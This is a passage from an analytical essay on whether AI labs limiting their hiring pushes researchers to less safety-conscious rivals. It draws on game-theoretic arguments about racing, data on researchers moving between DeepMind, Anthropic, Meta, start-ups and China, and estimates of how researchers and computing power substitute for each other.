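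Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also offer some evidence on the mechanism, although they studied the opposite case. In their model, established companies hire more researchers than they would otherwise want, because doing so raises pay and makes it harder for new competitors to staff up. Consistent with this, their data show that fewer new firms appeared in industries where established companies spent more on research, and the pattern was stronger where the supply of researchers was less elastic. If careful labs hired less, the same mechanism would make it easier for new entrants to recruit. These correlations across industries don't prove that hiring was the cause, but they are about the nearest thing available to an observation of this kind of displacement.

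One could in principle count the uncovered share s, after deciding who is a researcher and which developers a restraint covers. The demand elasticity ε is a guess. Demand for most kinds of labor changes less than proportionally with pay, which would put ε below 1 and reduce leakage, but AI developers with plenty of cash and computing power may be unusual. Some indirect evidence on q comes from what happens to researchers' output when they change employers.

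The risk ratio k is the least certain of the five. Nobody has a good way to measure it, and developers' safety grades aren't a substitute. One possible check is the odds people give when they argue about racing. In Dearnaley's illustration, the chance of disaster doubles from 20% to 40% if a rival finishes first instead of your lab. If k were likewise 2 and q were 0.5, the break-even leakage rate would be 100%, and restraint could at worst leave total risk unchanged. But those odds compare outcomes by who finishes first, while k compares the risk from each unit of work, so the two needn't match. Still, anyone who assumes a k of 4 or more assumes a bigger gap between developers than some people who argue for staying in the race do.

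Restraint raises risk when εs(qk − 1) is greater than η. If s = 0.4, ε = 1 and qk = 2, restraint raises risk when η is below 0.4, as most measured values are. If qk = 1.2, it does so only when η is below 0.08. The evidence that researchers rarely change fields therefore counts against restraint, but how strongly depends mostly on qk, which people are guessing.

### Losing the lead

The formula adds up work across developers but does not account for which one is ahead. Suppose a careful lab would reach some dangerous level of capability in 24 months and its less careful rival in 30. A hiring cap slows the careful lab by 20%, so it also needs 30 months. If the people it turned away speed the rival up by 10%, the rival gets there in a little over 27 months. The dangerous system arrives about three months later than it would have without the cap, but the less careful developer builds it. Even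 without displacement, the cap eliminates the careful lab's six-month lead.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives one version of the argument that holding back cedes the frontier, based on what safety researchers need. Some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models, so a lab that falls far behind can no longer do the most useful safety research. Anthropic also acknowledged that research done in the name of safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and it listed hiring among the decisions this trade-off affects.

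A more recent version of the displacement argument concerns the industry as a whole. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains why the company no longer promises to meet its safety standards regardless of what competitors do. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, says more bluntly in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which gives a personal view, that it isn't good to get responsible companies to slow down alone when others won't. Karnofsky does allow that a unilateral pause could someday be the best way to sound the alarm. But a lab may be unable to show that its models are safe long before anyone can show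 convincingly that they are dangerous, and a company that pauses during that period may seem to be raising a false alarm.

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, comes closest to addressing displacement. Belrose was arguing against government pauses and predicted that a pause in some Western countries would cause a "brain drain of the least safety-conscious AI researchers" to labs elsewhere, many of whom could work remotely without moving. Belrose also expected governments outside the pause to spend more on AI while they had a chance to get ahead. That extra spending would push leakage above the formula's estimate, since the formula assumes that uncovered developers hire more only because pay has fallen.

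Belrose offers no data for the predicted brain drain. The prediction is also about a ban, which would leave committed capability researchers no legal way to do the work at home, whereas a hiring cap leaves most of them in their jobs. Belrose assumed that progress outside the pause would continue at a somewhat reduced pace, so the claim is that a pause would slow progress but make the remaining work more dangerous, which means a high k.

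All three authors assume, at least partly, that rivals will carry on regardless of what the careful lab does. Anthropic and Karnofsky also have an obvious interest in the conclusion, since it implies that a leading AI company should keep going. That doesn't make it wrong, and Belrose, who believed alignment was going rather well, reached a similar view from a very different starting point.

### Replies from Grace and Carlsmith

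Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, questioned whether AI development is really an arms race. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, compares some simple games. In the ordinary arms race, building weapons costs each player 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. Building is always the better choice, whatever the other side does. Grace then adds a 50% chance that building destroys everything, at a cost of 10 units to each player. The expected payoffs become:

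| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

With these payoffs, building is always best if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never best if it is above 90%. In between, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and the thresholds would shift if they changed. But the example shows that the possibility of a rival building it isn't enough to justify building it yourself.

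Grace's other reply applies even when the rival is definitely racing. In a spreadsheet model, two developers divide their effort between safety and capability, and half of each side's safety work also benefits the other. Putting everything into safety is the best choice in this model even under conditions that seem to favor racing: unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival invests nothing in safety, and the rival is somewhat more likely to make poor use of AI that works as intended. A developer that does this is certain to lose, but its work gets the rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more than a 50% chance of winning with an unsafe system.

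Grace's argument answers the claim that a lab must stay in front, but only if the rival uses the safety work. If the rival ignores it, the careful lab has given up its lead for nothing. The model also doesn't include displaced researchers. In the model, the effort the careful lab takes out of capability work goes into safety, whereas under a hiring cap some of it would go to the rival. The argument therefore supports moving capability researchers into safety work much better than it supports not hiring them.

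Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a similar point about incentives in a 2026 essay on slowing AI development. Suppose your country and another could each build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it and the other doesn't, 60% if the other country builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is certain to rush, you have good reason to rush too, because 50% is better than 60% and you would rather your own side won. But if the other country holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%. Both countries may then prefer to go slowly, even without a treaty.

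Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters do best by cooperating but each will chase a hare instead if they expect the others to. Beliefs about the rival therefore matter a great deal, and expecting it not to cooperate can cause cooperation to fail.

On Carlsmith's figures, rushing gives a 50% risk of extinction, while holding back gives 10% if the rival also holds back and 60% if it doesn't. For a developer that cares only about extinction and is unsure what its rival will do, holding back is therefore safer if there is more than a 20% chance that the rival will too. That is a fairly low bar with one rival. With four rivals deciding independently, each would have to be about 67% likely to hold back for there to be a 20% chance that all four do. Real developers watch each other, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, but the calculation gives some idea of why agreement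 is harder among many companies than between two.

Carlsmith doesn't claim that the incentives favor slowing down. Some developers may not believe in the danger, and they will rush regardless of what others do. Carlsmith also thinks that people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that restraint can give authoritarian governments an advantage. Karnofsky goes further and doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. If he is right, the chance that rivals hold back is close to zero and the 10% outcome can't be reached.

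There is a little evidence on whether rivals follow a careful lab's example. After Anthropic published its first scaling policy in 2023, 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But publishing a framework is a far smaller sacrifice than turning away good researchers, and several companies have since weakened theirs. Grace points to technologies that countries have mostly left alone without any formal agreement, such as the genetic manipulation of human embryos, but none of them had nearly as much money behind it as AI has now.

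How much a lab can hold back without being overtaken also depends on its lead. Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a developer that is well ahead uses the gap to slow down and work on safety, and "dropping out of the race" when it slows down even though others will pass it. Burning a lead avoids most of the objection that slowing down cedes the frontier, but it can last only as long as the lead does. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would take a little over two years to catch up with a leader that had stopped completely. A rival with the same computing power and slightly worse methods would need much less time, and hiring the leader's former researchers could shorten that time further.

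Hiring restraint is also harder for competitors to see than a pause in training. If a lab quietly hires 50 fewer people, its rivals learn nothing that would make them more willing to slow down, but they can still recruit those 50. In a stag hunt, players cooperate only if they expect the others to do the same, so the lab would have to announce its limit. It could make the limit conditional on others adopting one. Anthropic's scaling policy already makes some commitments on safety measures, though not on hiring, conditional on the company being confident that other relevant developers are meeting the same standards.

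## Where AI researchers go when they leave a lab

Records of job moves show which employers attract AI researchers. They are the best available guide to where displaced researchers would end up, because someone a careful lab rejects will probably choose from much the same employers as someone who leaves one. But the records don't measure leakage rates, because hiring restraint didn't cause these moves, and because a company that recruits one researcher may turn down another.

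### Rival labs

Zeki Data, a British company that sells information about technical workers, has the most detailed figures. In August 2026 it used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at 10 companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported Zeki's finding that 25% of the people who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

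On the AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI both score higher than DeepMind, and Meta scores much lower. So at least 39% of the leavers joined a more careful company and at least 21% joined a less careful one. Nolan doesn't say where the remaining 40% went. If they all joined less careful developers, which is very unlikely, the 21% would rise to 61%.

If Anthropic had not been hiring, and the people who joined it had gone to the other destinations in the same proportions as their colleagues, about 28 of every 100 would have gone to Meta, 19 to OpenAI and 53 to the employers Nolan doesn't name. The real number for Meta would probably be lower, because people who choose Anthropic probably care more about safety than the average researcher who leaves, and because some of them would have stayed at DeepMind.

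A researcher who stays at Meta because Anthropic has no openings adds as much to Meta's staff as one who moves there for the same reason, so staying can also be a form of displacement. Many researchers could be in this position, because far more people move to Anthropic than leave it. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, that found engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic was growing quickly and had many jobs to fill, so these ratios don't prove that researchers preferred it by that margin, but they suggest that a hiring freeze there would keep many people at their current labs.

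Zeki also compared how many people each company hires with how many it loses.

| Company | Hires per departure | Period | Annual growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | not reported |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | third quarter of 2026 | 27% |

DeepMind's ratio has fallen a long way from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023, although the company still hires more people than it loses. These ratios also depend on how fast a company is growing. A lab that hires 44 researchers a year and loses 2 has a ratio of 22 to 1. If it caps hiring at 10 and still loses 2, the ratio drops to 5 to 1. A lab that restrained its hiring would therefore look in these data as if it were becoming less attractive to researchers.

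DeepMind has gained specialists in language models and multimodal systems (models that handle images and sound as well as text), although Zeki reports a net loss. Zeki bases this on the percentages of leavers and joiners who specialized in these areas, which were 19.2% and 15.6%. But DeepMind still hires about two people for each one who leaves, so for every 100 departures it loses about 19 of these specialists and gains about 31. They probably make up a smaller share of the staff than before. The newcomers may also be less experienced, which the percentages don't measure.

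The data have other weaknesses. Nolan notes that public information may undercount the people in these roles. Those who join a secretive start-up or a foreign developer seem most likely to be missing, and those destinations matter a lot for leakage. Zeki left out managers and executives, so some of the most senior moves may not appear. DeepMind's latest ratio covers a single quarter of 2026, while the others cover 2025. Non-compete clauses can also delay moves, so the data may not yet show a new employer for some people who have left. Zeki also has a product to sell, and a press release from Zeki Data (2025) calls its dataset the most accurate of its kind ever created.

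Researchers also often move in groups, which averages don't show. John Jumper moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026, and Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel soon followed. All three had worked on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Of the 29 people named as authors on the AlphaFold2 paper, 13 have now left the company. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* observed that one or two key hires can attract others, and that a major departure can set off more. If a careful lab turns down one well-connected researcher, the people who would have followed may end up elsewhere too.

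### Why people left DeepMind

DeepMind lost researchers around the time it tightened its rules on publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

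Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. That is plausible for people who came to do open-ended science. One former engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, but then had to build products for Google.

But the timing is weak evidence, because much else changed over the same period. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees blamed the departures on aggressive offers from rivals, 60-hour weeks, and the chance to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Others objected to a deal that lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June 2026 and named that deal as the trigger.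 DeepMind had also reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 authors to other projects, which might explain some of the departures from that team.

The leavers' destinations also don't fit well with the idea that researchers left DeepMind mainly to publish freely. A quarter of them chose Anthropic, and Yao (2025), in *My infant year as an AI researcher*, written after a year there, mentions that people doing core research no longer write papers. The publication rules may have mattered more to people who went to universities, who would be somewhere in the unexplained 40%. A better test would compare departures from teams that the embargo affected with departures from teams that it didn't, before and after it began.

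Of the competing explanations, DeepMind's lag behind its rivals offers the clearest lesson for hiring restraint. When Nolan was writing in August, Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and staff said they were frustrated at having to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic for the second time in four years. A lab that deliberately slows its hiring may also fall behind, and then lose people it wanted to keep. If those people joined less careful developers, they would count toward the leakage rate, just as rejected applicants would. However, the evidence consists of a few anonymous interviews, and researchers who agree with a decision to slow down might mind falling behind less than researchers whose company has missed its deadlines.

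Shares in a private company can make early employees very rich, but that attraction should fade after the company goes public. Axios adds that top researchers also consider a company's prospects of leading the field and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. A careful lab has an advantage on responsibility, but it could lose the advantage on prospects if it stopped trying to lead.

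### Start-ups and open-weight developers

Some researchers leave to start their own companies, and investors will fund them heavily. David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo and spent nearly 13 years at DeepMind, left to launch Ineffable Intelligence in London in 2026. According to Nolan, its first major funding round raised $1.1 billion and valued the company at $5.1 billion. In August, DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start Discovery Loop. Founders like these don't need another lab to hire them, and an agreement that named every existing AI developer would not cover companies founded later.

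Reflection AI is the best-documented example of a start-up founded by former frontier-lab researchers that now publishes its models' weights. Its founders, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, left DeepMind in early 2024. According to FutureSearch, the company spent its first year working in secret on software agents that write code, then launched publicly in March 2025 with $130 million. In October 2025 it raised $2 billion and rebranded itself as America's open frontier lab. It published the weights of its first open model, Beam, on October 16, 2026.

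The company the founders started after leaving DeepMind became an open-weight developer only later, so anyone who classified it in 2024 would have put it in the wrong category. The founders took more than two and a half years to release a large open model, so a new company might contribute little to capability within the year or two that a restraint is meant to gain. A researcher who joined an established developer could be useful much sooner.

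Beam has about 501 billion parameters and a permissive Apache 2.0 license, according to Turing Post. Reflection's chief executive argues that customers can own intelligence only if it is open (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). The company also argues that openness improves safety, as eeNews Europe reported when Reflection raised the $2 billion. Outside researchers can examine an open model more closely than one they can only use over the internet. But a flaw they find after release will remain in any copy that its owner doesn't replace.

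How much risk the release adds depends on what was already available. By the companies' own scores, neither Beam nor Muse Spark Open, which Meta had released a day earlier, matched the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well AI agents complete command-line tasks (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Someone looking for the most capable open model to misuse would therefore have had little reason to choose Beam, at least for that kind of work. FutureSearch gives Reflection only an 11% chance of having the leading open-weight model at any time before 2028.

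This is a reason to give a trailing open-weight developer a lower risk ratio than a leading one with the same safety practices, though the added risk is still above zero. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*, point out that Beam gives Western companies and governments an option if they can't or won't use Chinese models, so more organizations will probably run powerful open models. A displaced researcher who helped Reflection overtake the Chinese developers would also add far more risk than one who helped it stay just behind them.

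Mistral is a more established competitor for European researchers. One former DeepMind researcher and two from Meta founded it in 2023. In 2022–23, DeepMind accounted for 49% of the hiring that Zeki tracked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa for research and advanced engineering jobs. By 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%, and Zeki names Mistral and Anthropic as the main beneficiaries. These are shares of hiring, so they don't show how many people moved from DeepMind to Mistral. Anthropic ranks first on the AI Safety Index and Mistral ranks last. If Anthropic hired less in Europe, Mistral would be an obvious alternative for people who want to stay there.

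There is little evidence on safety practices at the newer companies. The index did not grade Reflection, Ineffable Intelligence or Discovery Loop. An ungraded company isn't necessarily careless, and one that is a few months old has had little time to build a record. Its founders may also bring good habits with them. But a small start-up has fewer people to spare for safety testing, and investors who have paid for a fast result may not want to wait for that testing.

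Other departing researchers want to work on safety. *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models*, a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle in August 2026, described a planned venture that is partly a reaction against using AI to oversee AI. If restraint at a large lab pushed people toward ventures like this one, their move could reduce risk. A count of researchers leaving for start-ups would not distinguish them from people building the next frontier model.

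### Moves to China

An American law or an agreement among American labs would probably leave Chinese developers free to hire, so many people worry that researchers would join them. Studies of how many researchers do this seem contradictory at first.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China, worked at US institutions in 2019, and had a paper accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten were at Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Because the group is small, the true share returning to China could easily have been anywhere from about 5% to 18%, even if the sample was random.

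The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) found more movement. It examined almost 4,000 people who wrote 600 randomly chosen papers from the 2025 conference, and compared them with earlier data from the think tank MacroPolo. Among Chinese authors who had earned graduate degrees abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025.

The two studies cover different people. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers who were in the US in 2019, so they excluded everyone who had already gone home. The Economist included people who had returned at any time and from any country. If 12 of every 100 foreign-trained Chinese researchers were back in China in 2019, and 10% of the other 88 returned over the next six years, the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, about 21 would be back by 2025. That increase would account for a little over half of the rise from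 12% to 28%.

The rest may come from newer graduates, who could be more willing to return than the 2019 group. It may also come from changes in who publishes. Researchers who join secretive American labs tend to disappear from conference data, while Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, according to The Economist. Both would raise the share of authors who work in China without anyone moving there. The delay before people return also matters, because many recent graduates haven't yet reached the point of deciding whether to go home, according to China Research Collective's *China AI Atlas*, an informal analysis of researchers' career histories.

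An earlier Economist article, *America is foolishly waving goodbye to thousands of Chinese boffins*, looked at foreigners who complete AI doctorates in the US. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, continued MacroPolo's work with a much larger sample of more than 10,000 conference authors.

| Group | Share working in China | Source |
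|---|---|---|
| Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in 2019 | 10% by 2025 | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| Chinese conference authors with foreign graduate degrees | 12% in 2019, 28% in 2025 | The Economist |
| Non-American graduates of US doctoral programs in AI | 4% in 2019, 8% in 2022 | *America is foolishly waving goodbye to thousands of Chinese boffins* |
| Conference authors with Chinese undergraduate degrees | 57% in 2022, 69% in 2025 | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |

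The last row covers the largest group, and most of the people in it who work in China also did their graduate studies there. China's share of researchers has therefore grown more because people stayed than because people returned. The Carnegie study attributes this partly to a booming job market in China and partly to tighter US visa rules. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of authors working in the US fell from 46% to 34%, while the share working in China rose from 27% to 41%.

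Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) that the problem a shrinking supply of students poses for American science "may ultimately be larger than the departures". Hiring restraint could make that problem worse. A student in Beijing who expects American labs to have few openings may decide not to study in the US, and then take a job with a Chinese developer. No record of people leaving American labs would show this displacement.

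Still, the US attracts far more researchers from China than it loses to China. In the Carnegie data, 30 researchers of Chinese origin work in the US for every American-origin researcher who works in China, down from 46 in 2022. Lee says Silicon Valley companies often pay two or three times what Chinese technology companies offer. Someone who leaves a careful American lab over money would therefore usually earn more at another American company than at a Chinese one.

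Conference data also provide little information about the staff of frontier labs. Of the 87 people in Sheehan and Zhuang's group who stayed in the US, 40 were professors and six were still completing their training. Only 41 worked for companies, and many of those were at large technology firms such as Apple or Amazon that are not usually considered frontier labs.

### How a few departures can matter a great deal

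Five of the ten researchers who went to China became professors. Two took senior positions at large technology companies, and two founded start-ups. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned in 2023 to start Moonshot AI. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the best open-weight models. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American start-ups now build on Kimi and other Chinese models.

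Even a low leakage rate can therefore have a large effect on risk. Suppose restraint displaces ten researchers. Nine of them contribute half as much to AI capability in their new jobs as they would have at the covered lab, and the tenth founds a successful developer and contributes 20 times as much. The founder raises the average relative productivity q from 0.5 to 2.45. If work at the new employers is four times as risky, this increase lowers the break-even leakage rate from 50% to about 10%. The figure of 20 is invented, but the example shows why it may matter more to know whether a restraint displaces any future founders than exactly how many people it displaces.

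Singling out a success like Yang's can exaggerate the effect of one researcher's departure. Most people who leave a lab don't found a company comparable to Moonshot, and someone else might have built a similar one if Yang had stayed in the US. China has plenty of strong researchers who never studied abroad. According to The Economist, none of the core contributors to DeepSeek R1, the model that surprised American labs in January 2025, held a foreign degree. One returning researcher should make less difference to a developer that can hire many capable people at home.

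A returning researcher may make local colleagues more productive. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarizes a working paper that analyzed 600,000 papers in chemistry, physics and the life sciences. When Chinese scientists first wrote a paper with someone who had returned from abroad, the quality of their work, measured by citations, rose about 8% that year and about 15% within three years. The comparison included only scientists who already had coauthors outside China, to separate the effect of working with a returnee from the benefit of working with foreigners in general. At a typical institution, one more returnee was also associated with a 17% gain among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee.

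That 17% gain would be very large if returnees caused all of it, but they may choose institutions that are already improving, and the analysis can only partly correct for this. The gains were weak or absent in the life sciences, so they may not appear in AI either. According to Lee, they might appear because researchers bring tacit knowledge with them, such as a sense of which questions are worth pursuing.

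### Two researchers named Yao Shunyu

Yao Shunyu's well-known departure from Anthropic involved both money-making capability work and politics. Yao, a physicist, joined in October 2024 and worked mostly on improving the capabilities of Anthropic's models, according to Yao's website. Yao resigned on September 19, 2025 and started at Google DeepMind ten days later.

Yao wrote that about 40% of the reason for leaving Anthropic was strong disagreement with its statements about China, especially an announcement that called it an "adversarial nation". Yao believed that most people at Anthropic would also disagree with that description, but saw no way to stay. The other 60% involved internal company matters that Yao couldn't disclose.

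Another researcher named Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. The two are easy to confuse because they are friends and were in the same year at Tsinghua University. In Sozai's *Yao Shunyu*, the transcript of a 2026 interview, the physicist explains that the Tencent scientist studied computer science from the start and then went to Princeton, while the physicist went to Stanford. Anyone who merges the two careers will wrongly conclude that a researcher left Anthropic for a Chinese company.

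The distinction matters for leakage because the physicist moved capability work from the company ranked first in the AI Safety Index to the one ranked third, while the other Yao went to a company not graded in the index.

Researchers' reasons for leaving a lab can be a poor guide to where they go next. The physicist left over remarks about China, and he had a friend at Tencent who may have tried to recruit him. But he told the interviewer that he chose DeepMind because his main aim was to learn something different.

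How a lab explains a hiring limit could also affect how many researchers it loses. The Economist estimates that about 35% of conference authors at American institutions have Chinese undergraduate degrees. If a lab presented its limit as part of a plan to keep America ahead of China, it might drive out some of these researchers, including people whose jobs the limit would not have affected.

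## Which researchers are displaced and what they change at the new employer

How much a displaced researcher adds to risk depends partly on who the researcher is, and different restraints push out different people.

### Who leaves under each kind of restraint

If a hiring cap makes a lab hire 80 people instead of 100, it turns away the 20 it ranked lowest. They are probably weaker researchers than the other 80, so they would contribute less at a rival, but they would also have contributed less at the careful lab. Suppose an average recruit adds 1 unit of capability work at the careful lab or 0.5 at a rival, while a recruit near the cutoff adds 0.6 or 0.3. Relative productivity q is 0.5 for both. Turning away weaker candidates rather than average ones therefore reduces the benefit of the cap and the damage from displacement by the same proportion, and the break-even leakage rate doesn't change.

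Who is displaced also depends on how the lab ranks applicants. If it favors those who share its concern about safety, the ones near the cutoff will be capable people who care less about safety, and rivals will hire them.

A lab that caps pay loses the people with the best outside offers. Everyone who leaves for higher pay has another job waiting, while a rejected applicant may not. Employers also tend to offer the most to people they can use especially well, so those who leave probably have an above-average q. A huge offer doesn't prove this, though, because a rich company that is falling behind may overpay. The people who turn such offers down are likely the ones who care most about the lab's mission.

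A lab's caution can drive researchers away even if the lab doesn't limit hiring. In early 2023, two former employees of Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups, said that excess caution and red tape had led some colleagues to look for jobs elsewhere, including at OpenAI. People who leave for this reason will probably be impatient with safeguards at their next employer too. But some red tape protects nobody, so being tired of waiting for approvals doesn't necessarily make a researcher careless.

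### Computing power

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on specialized chips, so a displaced researcher's contribution depends on how much computing power the new employer has. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a lab that minimizes its costs will increase its computing power per researcher by σ percent. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and good researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and researchers without enough chips can't do much. At zero, the lab needs researchers and computing power in fixed proportions.

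Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek using 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They compared computing power per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips. Computing power became much cheaper relative to people over this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of 2.58 indicates that researchers and computing power are strong substitutes.

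However, the companies' largest models were also growing, and researchers may need experiments close to the size of those models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that researchers and large experiments are nearly perfect complements.

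These estimates have very different implications for q. Suppose the careful lab and the new employer use equally good methods, and computing accounts for a share γ (gamma) of the careful lab's research spending. If the new employer has c times as much computing power per researcher, the production function that Whitfill and Wu use gives

q = [γ × c^((σ − 1)/σ) + 1 − γ]^(1/(σ − 1))

The table below sets γ at two thirds, which is a rough figure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the estimate behind it, that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. The columns for σ = 1 and σ = 0 show the formula's limits at those values. For σ = 0, c is the number of large experiments per researcher, because the −0.10 estimate concerns that ratio.

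| Computing power per researcher at the new employer, compared with the careful lab | q if σ = 2.58 | q if σ = 1 | q if σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Half | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Twice | 1.21 | 1.59 | 3 |

The new employer may be short of chips, for example because it is a Chinese company that US export controls prevent from buying the best ones. If σ is 2.58, a researcher with only a tenth as much computing power there is still 64% as productive. With a risk ratio of 4, the break-even leakage rate would then be about 39%. If σ is zero, the researcher adds nothing until the developer gets more chips, so the move does no harm in the meantime.

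If researchers and computing power are complements, one more researcher is worth up to three times as much at a developer with more chips than its staff can use as at the careful lab. A low σ therefore makes displacement less worrying when researchers go to companies that lack chips, but much more worrying when they go to rich, careless companies that have stockpiled them.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that the −0.10 estimate in particular could be badly wrong, because a constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90% of the computing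 power for research and development went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The definitions differ, and using the wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true one had stayed constant. Still, the gap between one to three and nine to one shows how little outsiders know about how the companies divide their computing power.

The 2.58 estimate is also fragile. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which would make researchers and computing power weak complements. Using only data from 2020 onward gives 1.49, with a margin of error that includes 1. The estimate for large experiments was steadier, staying between −0.77 and 0.13 in every check, but all those checks rely on the same weak data on research computing.

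Whitfill and Wu also coauthored the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. It suggests giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing power or, much more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A lab considering a hiring cap could ask its own managers this first. Their answers would show how much the cap might slow the lab down, but not how useful the researchers it didn't hire would be to a competitor.

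### What researchers learned in their last job

The knowledge that researchers take with them also affects q. Economists call it "learning by hiring" when a company acquires methods it lacked by recruiting people from a more knowledgeable employer. Much of this knowledge is hard to write down, such as how to tell early that a training run is going wrong.

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) found in *AI Spillover is Different* that companies became more productive when they hired AI workers from businesses that had invested in AI. The gains were two to three times as large as the equivalent gains from hiring workers with traditional IT skills. The study used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023, covering over 16,000 US companies.

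Companies gained significantly from hiring people who had worked in organizations with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experimentation, and little from hiring others. Such organizations seem to produce generalists, who can apply what they know in a new setting. Frontier labs probably fit this description better than most companies do, so their former staff may be unusually good at passing on what they know. But Wang and colleagues measured productivity across all sorts of businesses, not progress in frontier research.

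Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, studied the network of moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They ranked companies with PageRank, the method Google developed for web pages, which gives a company a high score if it recruits from other high-scoring companies. A rise of one standard deviation in this score was associated with a 2.3% higher company value the following year, after accounting for staff numbers, assets and cash. With the score and those other factors held constant, companies with more AI workers weren't worth more, and if anything were worth slightly less.

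In a second test, Li and colleagues compared companies whose rank had risen sharply with similar companies whose rank hadn't. The companies that had risen were worth about 10% more over the following years. Their revenue also grew, but there was no clear increase in their earnings.

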